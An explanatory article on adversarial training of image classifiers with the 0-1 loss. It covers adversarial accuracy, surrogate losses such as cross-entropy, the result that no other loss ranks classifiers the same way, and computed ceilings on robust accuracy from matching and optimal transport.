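# Adversarial training with the 0-1 loss: whether it can reach optimal adversarial accuracy, and why the loss is hard to differentiate

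## What are adversarial accuracy and the 0-1 loss?

In adversarial training, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories) learns from inputs that an attacker has altered, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change its answer. Researchers judge the classifier by its adversarial accuracy, which is the share of inputs it labels correctly whatever small change the attacker makes. The 0-1 loss is the loss function that matches this measure, because it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In practice, almost all adversarial training minimises a smoother loss instead, because the 0-1 loss gives ordinary training algorithms no slope to follow. It is therefore unclear whether the resulting classifier has the highest possible adversarial accuracy.

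### Adversarial examples

A classifier computes a score for each possible label of an input x and predicts the label with the highest score. In a neural network that classifies images, x is a list of pixel values, and the scores also depend on the network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel an image by changing it so little that a person hardly notices. They called the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives an example in which a network labels a picture "panda" but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy and colleagues produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.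 They also altered randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labeled them as ostriches.

Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but 51% of the predictions were still right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. Robustness to attack therefore needs its own measure, because a classifier can do well on noisy inputs and still fail completely against someone who looks for the worst change.

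### The perturbation budget and adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy is only meaningful if the attacker is limited, because an unlimited attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus. Usually, the attacker may add any perturbation δ to the input whose size, measured in a stated norm, is at most a perturbation budget ε. The two most common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

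*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the budgets that most papers now use. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or eight brightness steps on an ordinary 8-bit image, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

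These values are small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. The definition depends on this, since it counts any change of label as a mistake, so it fails for large budgets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. Even with sensible budgets, withstanding small changes in a norm is only a minimum requirement, because a real attacker might rotate the image or shift its colours, and neither counts as a small change in these norms.

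Adversarial accuracy, often called robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly with no perturbation. Since the attacker can choose δ = 0, any input the classifier gets wrong without perturbation also counts against adversarial accuracy, which therefore can't exceed clean accuracy.

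Clean accuracy is easy to compute, but adversarial accuracy usually isn't, because it depends on every point in a region with thousands of dimensions. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known) even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs. The difference can be large. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 50.0% against an attack of 7 steps and 45.8% against the same kind of attack with 20 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 published models with a combination of four attacks called AutoAttack. For 13 of them, accuracy was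 more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and most published figures for adversarial accuracy are accuracies under AutoAttack rather than exact values.

By that test, there is still a lot of room for improvement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average adversarial accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for the 8/255 budget. The most robust model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an adversarial accuracy of 75.28%, so it classifies about 18% of the images correctly only when they are not attacked. The best ordinary classifier, with no adversarial training, has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

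### The 0-1 loss and the margin

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and the training algorithm tries to make the average loss small. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over a set of inputs is the error rate, or 1 minus the clean accuracy.

The adversarial 0-1 loss is the largest value the 0-1 loss takes on any perturbation within the budget. It is 1 if at least one such perturbation causes a misclassification and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1 minus the adversarial accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) treats it as the target loss of adversarially robust classification, meaning the loss that defines success at the task, whatever loss the training algorithm uses.

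With two labels, the adversarial loss has a simple geometric form, which Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) use as their starting point in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. A classifier splits the input space into a plus region and a minus region. The average adversarial 0-1 loss is the share of data that consists of minus points in or within ε of the plus region and plus points in or within ε of the minus region. A point therefore has a loss of 1 if it is on the wrong side of the border, or on the right side but within ε of the other region.

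The margin is the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label. A prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, so the 0-1 loss depends only on the margin's sign. Conventions differ for a margin of exactly zero. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts every tie as an error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) uses two labels and a single score, and predicts plus when the score is above zero and minus otherwise, including ties. The choice matters only for points exactly on the border between labels.

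The attacker tries to lower the margin, and an input is still classified correctly under attack if the lowest margin within the budget is positive. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b and a budget of ε in the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that this reduces the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights w. The sum grows with the number of input coordinates, so in an image with thousands of pixels, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Deep networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to search for the perturbation that lowers the margin most.

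### Training as a game

Goodfellow and colleagues already described adversarial training as a game against an adversary. Mądry and colleagues wrote down the form that has since become standard, one minimisation wrapped around one maximisation:

*minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]*

Here y is the true label of x and L is a loss. The attacker, who knows θ, performs the inner maximisation by picking the worst δ separately for each input. The defender performs the outer minimisation by picking one θ for all inputs. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

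If L is the 0-1 loss, the bracket is the adversarial 0-1 loss, and a θ that solves the problem has the highest adversarial accuracy that the classifier's design allows. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) treat this version as the real goal in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, but it is hard to solve because neural networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm computes how the loss would change with a tiny change in each parameter, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The 0-1 loss almost never responds to a tiny change, so gradient descent usually has no direction to step in.

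The usual solution is to train with a surrogate loss, which replaces the 0-1 loss and is easier to optimise. The most common surrogate is cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and then takes minus the logarithm of the probability p of the true label. With two labels, cross-entropy is about 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.67 at p = 0.51 and 0.71 at p = 0.49. It barely changes between p = 0.51 and p = 0.49, where the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1. It also keeps falling as p rises from 0.51 to 0.9, although the 0-1 loss is already 0.

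This trade makes sense for ordinary training because, as Robey and colleagues point out, the usual surrogates are upper bounds on the 0-1 loss, so a low average surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate. (For cross-entropy this requires logarithms to base 2. If the prediction is wrong, p is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 1.) Other surrogates are closer in shape to the 0-1 loss. The ramp loss, which Frank calls the ρ-margin loss, is 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins.

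In standard adversarial training, the attacker and the defender both use cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes the usual procedure. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and runs projected gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. Each step increases the cross-entropy, then moves the input back inside the budget if it has left. The defender then takes one gradient step on θ, using the perturbed inputs with their true labels, and the attacker starts again on the new network. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) states that cross-entropy is used only because the 0-1 loss is not differentiable.

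The procedure does produce more robust networks. In an early version with a one-step attack on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, leaving the error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against a seven-step attacker with a budget of 8/255 and reached the 45.8% mentioned above, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Ordinary training of their wide network gave a clean accuracy of 95.2%. We can't tell from these figures how close the networks came to the best possible adversarial accuracy, because nobody can compute that optimum for a network of this size.

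### Four points on a line

The optimum is easy to compute for a small enough problem. In this example, four points lie on a line. The points −2 and −0.6 have the label minus, and 0.2 and 2 have the label plus. The classifier has one parameter, a threshold t, and predicts plus when x > t and minus otherwise. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.5, so it can move each point by up to 0.5 in either direction.

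The attacker's best move is always the same. A minus point is in danger from the right, so the attacker pushes it 0.5 to the right, and it survives if it is still at or below t. A plus point goes 0.5 to the left and survives if it is still above t. This gives one condition per point:

- The point −2 moves to −1.5 and survives when t is at least −1.5.
- The point −0.6 moves to −0.1 and survives when t is at least −0.1.
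- The point 0.2 moves to −0.3 and survives when t is below −0.3.
- The point 2 moves to 1.5 and survives when t is below 1.5.

Adversarial accuracy changes only at these four values of t.

| Threshold t | −2 (minus) | −0.6 (minus) | 0.2 (plus) | 2 (plus) | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.5 | fails | fails | survives | survives | 2/4 |
| −1.5 up to −0.3 | survives | fails | survives | survives | 3/4 |
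| −0.3 up to −0.1 | survives | fails | fails | survives | 2/4 |
| −0.1 up to 1.5 | survives | survives | fails | survives | 3/4 |
| 1.5 and above | survives | survives | fails | fails | 2/4 |

Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end. The best adversarial accuracy is 3/4, because the two middle points are only 0.8 apart and would need to be at least 1 apart for a threshold to stay 0.5 away from both. The defender can protect only one of them, and the score is the same whichever one it is.

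Clean accuracy is 4/4 for every t from −0.6 up to 0.2. This range spans three rows of the table, with adversarial accuracies of 3/4, 2/4 and 3/4, so clean accuracy doesn't help choose between them. Most people would probably pick −0.2 by eye, which is halfway between the two middle points. At that threshold, both points have a margin of 0.4 (taking x − t as the score for plus and 0 as the score for minus). The attacker reduces each margin by 0.5, so both points are misclassified. Moving the threshold to 0 changes the margins to 0.6 for the point at −0.6 and 0.2 for the point at 0.2. After the attack they are 0.1 and −0.3, so the point at −0.6 is still classified correctly.

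## Does the 0-1 loss match adversarial accuracy exactly?

The 0-1 loss matches adversarial accuracy exactly, and the proof takes two lines. In it, 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

*1 − max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[wrong label at x + δ] = 1[right label at x + δ for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]*

*Averaged over (x, y): 1 − average adversarial 0-1 loss = adversarial accuracy*

This holds for every classifier, norm, budget and data distribution, on both training data and new data. If one classifier's average loss is 0.03 lower than another's, its adversarial accuracy is exactly 3 percentage points higher. Ranking classifiers by lowest loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them by highest adversarial accuracy.

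### What the identity takes for granted

The maximum in the first line corresponds to an attacker who finds an error whenever one exists. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that definitions of this kind only require a bad perturbation to exist, even if nobody could compute it in a reasonable time. With a real attack, the identity still holds between the loss and accuracy under that attack, but which of two classifiers is more accurate can depend on the attack. Le and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, A and B. A had the higher accuracy under one attack (72.13% against 69.73%), but B had the higher accuracy under a stronger one (67.46% against 65.84%).

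For the identity to hold, the loss and the accuracy must also treat tied scores the same way. Suppose an untrained network gives all ten CIFAR-10 labels the same score on every image. If the loss counts ties as errors, its average is 1, but evaluation code that picks the first tied label will report an accuracy of 10%, so the two numbers don't add up to 1. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) has a small mismatch of this sort in its definitions. Its classifier predicts plus when the score is zero, but its error formula counts a score of zero as an error for both labels.

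The last assumption is that the label y is still correct after the perturbation, which is why perturbation budgets are kept small. The identity holds without this assumption, because both sides compare the prediction with the original y, but adversarial accuracy then no longer measures how often the classifier is right.

### Three things that "flipping the label" can mean

An attacker changes x into x′ and the classifier gives x′ some label. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in what they compare that label with:

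- **Prediction change:** the label differs from the classifier's own prediction on x.
- **Corrupted instance:** the label differs from the true label of x.
- **Error region:** the label differs from the true label of x′.

The adversarial 0-1 loss uses the corrupted-instance definition. If small perturbations never change the true label, that definition agrees with the error-region definition. If the classifier is also right on every unperturbed input, all three definitions agree.

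Without those conditions, the two can differ greatly, as the four points on a line from the previous section show. Suppose the true label is plus for every x above 0 and minus otherwise, which fits all four points, and the budget is still 0.5. The table gives the share of points on which the attacker succeeds.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
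| Always plus | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Threshold t = 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Threshold t = −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |

The constant classifier has a perfect score under prediction change because no perturbation changes its prediction, but it is wrong on half of the points before any attack. On CIFAR-10, a program that answered "cat" to every image would be 100% robust in this sense and 10% accurate. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines robustness as the average perturbation needed to change a prediction, so it has to exclude constant classifiers, for which no such perturbation exists. Prediction change also counts corrections as successful attacks. At t = −1, the classifier wrongly labels the point −0.6 as plus, and moving the point to −1.1 counts as a successful attack even though it changes the prediction to minus, the correct label.

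The row for t = 0 shows a problem with the corrupted-instance definition. This classifier is correct everywhere on the line, yet it has an adversarial 0-1 loss of 1 on the point 0.2. The attacker moves that point to −0.3, where the true label is minus. The classifier correctly predicts minus, but the loss counts this as an error. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it always gives a perfect classifier an adversarial error of zero.

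The loss can also be too low. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are random strings of bits, where the true label is plus if certain bits are all 1. The learned rule has the same form but may list different bits. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits, the learned rule lists 40, and the attacker may flip 5. By their theorems, the attacker can turn every input into one that the learned rule misclassifies, usually by making the true label plus while the learned rule still answers minus. But the average adversarial 0-1 loss is only about 1/16, the share of inputs whose original label is plus, because the learned rule almost never answers plus and 5 flips rarely change that.

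Nobody can compute the error-region version for images, because it needs a true label for every perturbed image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this as the usual obstacle and uses the corrupted-instance definition of risk instead. That seems reasonable for images at the usual perturbation budgets, but it would be a poor choice for the bit strings.

### Clean errors and boundary errors

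Zhang and colleagues split the adversarial error, which is 1 minus adversarial accuracy, into two parts:

*adversarial error = clean error + boundary error*

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that the attacker can push to a wrong label. The equation holds because every input with an adversarial 0-1 loss of 1 falls into exactly one of two groups. Either the classifier is already wrong at δ = 0, which is a clean error, or it is right there and wrong at some other δ, which is a boundary error.

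In published results, the boundary error is usually larger than the clean error. Bunzel's averages for the 98 CIFAR-10 models give a boundary error of 34.1% and a clean error of 12.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which the two parts conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between minus and plus over intervals of width ε.

| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
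|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes exactly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always plus | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always change the answer of the classifier that follows the stripes. The constant classifier therefore has higher adversarial accuracy. However, the true label also changes within the budget around every input, so the assumption about labels never holds in this example. Under the error-region definition, the classifier that follows the stripes is better, with an error of 0 compared with 1 for the constant classifier. The example proves that clean and adversarial accuracy can conflict, but it is weaker evidence that they conflict for photographs, whose labels rarely change within a budget of 8/255.

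The adversarial 0-1 loss gives clean error and boundary error the same weight. For the four points, the threshold t = 0 has no clean error and a boundary error of 1/4, while t = −1 has a clean error of 1/4 and no boundary error, so both have a loss of 1/4. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting the two errors differently, and their training method TRADES does this with smooth substitutes for both. Any weight other than 1 on the boundary error would give these two thresholds different losses, so a weighted objective no longer ranks classifiers by adversarial accuracy.

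### Could another loss rank classifiers the same way?

If some smooth loss put classifiers in the same order as adversarial accuracy, nobody would need the 0-1 loss. Le and colleagues proved that no such loss exists. They asked which losses rank every pair of classifiers by adversarial accuracy on every finite data set and at every budget. The answer is only those of the form

*loss = b_y + a × (0-1 loss), with a > 0*

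where a is the same for all labels and b_y is a constant that may depend on the true label y. This is the 0-1 loss in different units, with the same flat regions and the same jump.

The attacker in the theorem is more general than the usual one because it can move some inputs further than ε if it moves others less. An exponent p controls how far it can take this trade-off. At p = ∞, no input can move further than ε, which is the ordinary attack. The theorem holds for every p from 1 to ∞.

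One direction of the proof is easy. The attacker can't change true labels, so the average of b_y is the same for every classifier, and what remains is a times the adversarial error. For the other direction, Le and colleagues start without an attacker and show that any loss of a different form misranks some pair. Cross-entropy with two labels can serve as an example:

- **Correct answers must all have the same loss.** Let one classifier give the true label a probability of 0.9 on 90% of the data and 0.1 on the rest. Its average cross-entropy is 0.33. Another classifier gives the true label 0.51 everywhere, so it makes no errors, but its average is 0.67. The classifier with 10% errors has the lower loss.
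- **Wrong answers must all have the same loss.** Let one classifier be narrowly wrong on 60% of the data, with a probability of 0.49 for the true label, and another be badly wrong on 40%, with a probability of 0.01. If both give the true label 0.99 elsewhere, the averages are 0.43 and 1.85. The classifier with more errors again has the lower loss.

A similar construction with two different labels shows that the jump a can't depend on the label. To extend the argument to the case with an attacker, Le and colleagues place the data points very far apart and keep each classifier's scores constant in a large ball around each point. An ordinary attacker can't move a point out of its ball, so the attack doesn't change the scores and the argument without an attacker applies. A pooling attacker can move a little of the data out, but the effect goes to zero as the distance between the points grows.

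Le and colleagues proved that the misranking can be almost total for many common losses. For any budget above zero, there is a data set on which a classifier with an adversarial error as close to 100% as desired has a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with an adversarial error of 0. The result covers cross-entropy, the negative of the margin, and the hinge and exponential losses. It requires that a confident correct answer have a lower loss than any wrong answer, and that a hesitant correct answer can have a loss at least about as high as the lowest loss for a wrong answer.

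For the ordinary attack, the construction needs only two data points with the same label. One is at 0 with 99% of the weight, and the other is at 3ε with 1%. Classifier A gives the true label a probability of 0.99 everywhere except at ε, where it gives 0.499. The attacker can move the point at 0 to ε but can't move the other point that far, so A has an adversarial error of 99%. Its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.99 × 0.695 + 0.01 × 0.010, or about 0.688. Classifier B gives the true label a probability of 0.501 everywhere. It has no adversarial errors but a slightly higher worst-case cross-entropy, 0.691.

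Nobody would train either of these classifiers, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often real networks behave this way, so Le and colleagues tested trained networks. They compared a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier with a clean accuracy of 84.59% on CIFAR-10, with eight other networks at a budget of 8/255. For each network, they collected a set of perturbed images and computed the highest error rate the attacker could cause with that set and, separately, the highest average cross-entropy. The ResNet-18's accuracy under attack was 58.54% at p = ∞, 25.19% at p = 2 and 12.89% at p = 1. One of the other networks had higher accuracy at all three values of p but also higher cross-entropy, so the two measures ranked this pair in opposite orders.

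Le and colleagues also tested each of the eight pairs on a data set of one unmodified image. They chose an image that one network misclassified, while the other correctly classified both the image and every perturbed version in its set. In all eight pairs, the network with the lower cross-entropy had an error rate of 100% and the other had an error rate of 0%. This can happen on a single image only when there are more than two labels, and CIFAR-10 has ten. For example, a network that gives the true label a probability of 0.3 is right if the other nine labels are all lower, and its cross-entropy is 1.20. If another network gives the true label 0.48 but a wrong label 0.5, it misclassifies the image with a cross-entropy of only 0.73. Because they picked the images to produce this effect, the test proves that such images exist for real networks but does not measure how common they are. The comparison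 on the full test set is better evidence that the problem matters in practice, though it rests on one pair.

### Why a shared minimum is easier to achieve

Ranking every pair of classifiers correctly is a much stronger requirement than having the minimum in the right place. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the data and has margins above ρ on the rest has an average ramp loss of 0.1, while one that is always right, but with margins of 0.1ρ, has an average of 0.9. The less accurate classifier has the lower loss, but neither is at the minimum. A third classifier that is always right with margins above ρ has a loss of 0, and training that reached a loss of 0 would leave no errors. With two labels, the ramp loss is adversarially consistent, meaning that driving its worst-case average to the minimum also drives the adversarial 0-1 loss to its minimum.

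That guarantee assumes that the defender can choose any classifier. If the choice is limited, the loss has to be lowest for the available classifier with the highest adversarial accuracy. In the four-point example, the defender can only choose the threshold t. With the same scores as in the previous section, the average worst-case cross-entropy is lowest at about t = −0.125, where it is 0.474, compared with 0.475 at t = 0. But the adversarial accuracy is 2/4 at t = −0.125 and 3/4 at t = 0, so a defender who minimises cross-entropy perfectly classifies one fewer point correctly under attack than one who minimises the 0-1 loss.

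## How high can adversarial accuracy go?

The highest adversarial accuracy that any classifier can reach, called the ceiling, depends on the data and the perturbation budget, and it can be well below 100%. In the four-point example, the best threshold had an adversarial accuracy of 3/4, and no other classifier, including a neural network, can do better. The points −0.6 (minus) and 0.2 (plus) are 0.8 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move both of them to −0.2. Whichever label a classifier gives −0.2 is wrong for one of the two points.

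In general, two points with different labels conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can move both to the midpoint. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the highest possible adversarial accuracy from the list of conflicts when there are two labels.

### Two labels

The conflicts form a graph, with a dot for each data point and a line joining each conflicting pair. A classifier fails on at least one end of every line, so the points it fails on must touch every line. Conversely, if a set of points touches every line, no two points outside the set conflict, so a classifier can give each of those outside points its correct label everywhere within ε. The lowest possible number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line.

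Finding this set is hard in an arbitrary graph, but here every line joins a plus point to a minus point. For such graphs, König's theorem equates the size of the smallest set with the size of the largest matching, which is the largest number of lines that have no end points in common. Fast algorithms exist for finding it. The ceiling is then

*1 − (size of the largest matching) / (number of points)*

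The table applies this to the four points at different budgets. Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end.

| Budget ε | New conflict | Largest matching | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | none | 0 | 4/4 |
| 0.4 up to 1.1 | −0.6 with 0.2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1.1 up to 1.3 | −2 with 0.2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1.3 up to 2 | −0.6 with 2 | 2 | 2/4 |
| 2 and above | −2 with 2 | 2 | 2/4 |

The conflict that appears at 1.1 does not lower the best possible adversarial accuracy, because accepting an error on the point 0.2 already resolves it. From 1.3 on, no classifier has higher adversarial accuracy than one that always answers plus.

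Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport to prove a more general version, which also covers continuous distributions. They pair the plus data with the minus data and count each pair as 0 if its points are at most 2ε apart and as 1 otherwise. If the two labels are equally common, the lowest possible adversarial 0-1 loss is ½ × (1 − the lowest average over all pairings). For the four points at ε = 0.5, the pairing with the lowest average joins 0.2 to −0.6, which counts as 0, and 2 to −2, which counts as 1. The average is 1/2, so the lowest loss is 1/4, as before. Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives bounds from optimal transport and computes them by matching.

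The ceiling is useful for choosing a budget. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, computed it for several tabular data sets with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 had no effect on the ceiling for the cylinder-bands data set. For blood-transfusion, the same budget was so large that no model could beat always predicting the more common label, so an experiment on that data set at that budget can't distinguish a good training method from a useless one. At more sensible budgets, optimal decision trees with only one or two levels sometimes reached the ceiling.

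### Three or more labels

With three labels, a list of conflicting pairs is no longer enough to determine the highest possible adversarial accuracy. Suppose three equally common points, each with its own label, form an equilateral triangle, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If the sides are between about 1.73ε and 2ε long, the attacker can move any two of the points to the same place, but not all three. If the sides are shorter, it can move all three to the centre.

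Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, handle this with a conflict hypergraph, in which a "hyperedge" can join more than two points. A set of points with different labels forms a hyperedge if the attacker can move all of them to one place. Let p_v be the share of the data at point v, and let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels v correctly after the worst perturbation. The ceiling is the solution of a linear program:

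*maximise the sum of p_v × q_v, with every q_v ≥ 0 and the sum of q_v over each hyperedge ≤ 1*

The last condition holds because the classifier's probabilities for the different labels at one place can't add up to more than 1.

In this program, q_v can be a fraction, which means that the classifier may choose its label at random. The attacker knows the probabilities but has to pick the perturbation before the classifier draws a label. A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label, so its q_v are all 0 or 1. For the triangle, the ceilings are:

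| Side of the triangle | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| above 2ε | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| between about 1.73ε and 2ε | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| at most about 1.73ε | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the middle row, every pair of points conflicts, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one point. A randomised classifier can flip a fair coin between the two possible labels wherever two points can meet, which gives each point a 1/2 chance of being labelled correctly. Randomising doesn't help in the bottom row, where all three points can meet at the same place. It also doesn't help in the middle row if one point has at least half the data, because always predicting that point's label is then optimal.

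With two labels, some deterministic classifier always reaches the ceiling, because the linear program then has a solution in which every q_v is 0 or 1. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better. The two results are compatible because the paper defines the game between attacker and classifier differently. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a randomised defence had an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for ordinary adversarial training. Both trained systems may be far below the ceiling, so this is weak evidence that the ceiling is higher for randomised classifiers.

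The linear program soon becomes too large to solve. The training set of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in each of ten classes, which gives about 10³⁷ sets of points to check as possible hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore ignore hyperedges above a certain size. This removes conditions from the program, which can raise the result but not lower it, so the result is still a valid upper limit on adversarial accuracy. They also compute a lower limit on what the best deterministic classifier can achieve. The two limits are nearly equal at the small budgets that researchers normally use, so neither large hyperedges nor randomisation can matter much at those budgets. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, there were about 3 million hyperedges with three points and 10 million with four, and including them did not change the result.

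### Ceilings for real images

Trained networks are far below these ceilings. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues studied the task of telling class 3 from class 7 in three image collections, using 2,000 training images per class and ℓ2 attacks. The networks had clean accuracies of 97% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Under attack, they made more errors than the conflicts between images required. Adversarial training stopped working altogether above attack budgets of 1.5 for CIFAR-10, 3.8 for MNIST and 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST.

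With three classes, Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap. They trained a network with TRADES to distinguish planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a budget where the lowest possible adversarial 0-1 loss was close to 0, the network's loss was not much better than 0.6. A program that always answered "plane" would have a loss of 0.67. Larger networks helped only a little, and only at small budgets. Dai and colleagues suggest that either the networks can't represent the best classifier or the training fails to find it.

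For all ten classes, they compared the ceiling with the best models on a leaderboard of certified networks, meaning networks with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given input. These are the figures from 2023:

| Data set and ℓ2 budget | Ceiling | Best certified model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.52 | 100% | 73% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 100% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 100% | 40% |
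| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 100% | 20% |

Certified scores usually count only the inputs for which a proof exists, so the true adversarial accuracy of these models may be higher.

The last row also gives a ceiling of 100% for the most common CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If an attacker changes all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 can therefore make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) reports that classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 (cats and dogs in the usual numbering) have no conflicts up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the standard one. By comparison, the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 figures has an adversarial accuracy of 75.28%.

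However, these ceilings are for particular collections of images, and the ceiling for all photographs could be lower. We would expect a few thousand images to be far apart in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Many possible photographs may lie between a cat and a dog in the training set, closer to each other than those two are. To try to account for this, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* replaces each image with a Gaussian cloud of points around it, which raises the lowest possible error. But the result depends on the assumed width of the clouds, and nobody knows which width is realistic for photographs. The computed ceilings do show that conflicts between the training images can't explain a low score on those images.

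### The ceiling for a whole distribution

Without an attacker, the best classifier for a known distribution is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at each input. This method fails when there is an attacker, because the loss at a point then depends on the classifier's predictions everywhere within ε of it. It isn't even obvious that a best classifier exists, since for every classifier there might be a slightly better one.

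For two labels, a best classifier exists. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that an adversarial Bayes classifier always exists if the attacker can move each point by up to and including ε, in any norm. (The extended version corrects two errors in the original paper's theorems.) They also showed that in one of the best classifiers, every point is in some ball of radius ε that has the same label throughout, so there are no thin slivers or tiny islands. Removing a sliver never increases the adversarial error, since the attacker can already push every point in it out to the other label. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved existence for an attacker who must stay strictly within ε. The best classifier need not be unique, and for the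 four points, t = −1 and t = 0 are both optimal.

A minimax theorem gives the error of the adversarial Bayes classifier. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved it for data with a probability density. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, removed that condition, so the theorem also applies to finite data sets:

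*minimum over classifiers f of the average adversarial 0-1 loss of f = maximum over P₀′ and P₁′ of the overlap of P₀′ and P₁′*

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- P₀ and P₁ are the minus data and the plus data. Think of each as an amount of sand spread over the input space, with one unit of sand in total.
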